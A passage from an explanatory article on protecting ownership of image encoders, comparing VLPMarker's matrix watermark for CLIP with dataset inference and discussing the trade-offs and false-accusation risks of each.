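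VLPMarker avoids most of this danger because it adds no trigger response to CLIP's weights. But if each account has its own matrix, a customer who checks a service by comparing embeddings from two accounts will find differences even when the service is honest. The customer can instead compare the similarities between pairs of pictures, which the matrix barely changes because it is nearly a rotation.

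### Proving ownership without planting anything

Dataset inference tests an encoder for traces of its training data. Jiang and colleagues describe a version by Dziedzic and colleagues for encoders trained on private pictures. The owner estimates how typical the suspect encoder's embeddings of those pictures are, then does the same for similar pictures that were not in the training data. If the suspect encoder was trained on the private pictures, their embeddings should have a higher likelihood than the others.

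This method leaves the encoder's accuracy unchanged and creates no trigger that could leak. It can also work for an encoder released without a watermark. But the owner needs private training pictures and access to the suspect encoder's embeddings, so the method doesn't help when a competitor's product returns only labels.

Its evidence is also less specific. Jiang and colleagues cite work that found many false accusations when someone had independently trained an encoder on similar data. In their own tests, the method often failed after fine-tuning or pruning, although they were comparing it with their own watermark. Even a correct result shows only that the suspect encoder learned from the owner's pictures, and a company that licensed the same pictures could have trained its encoder honestly.
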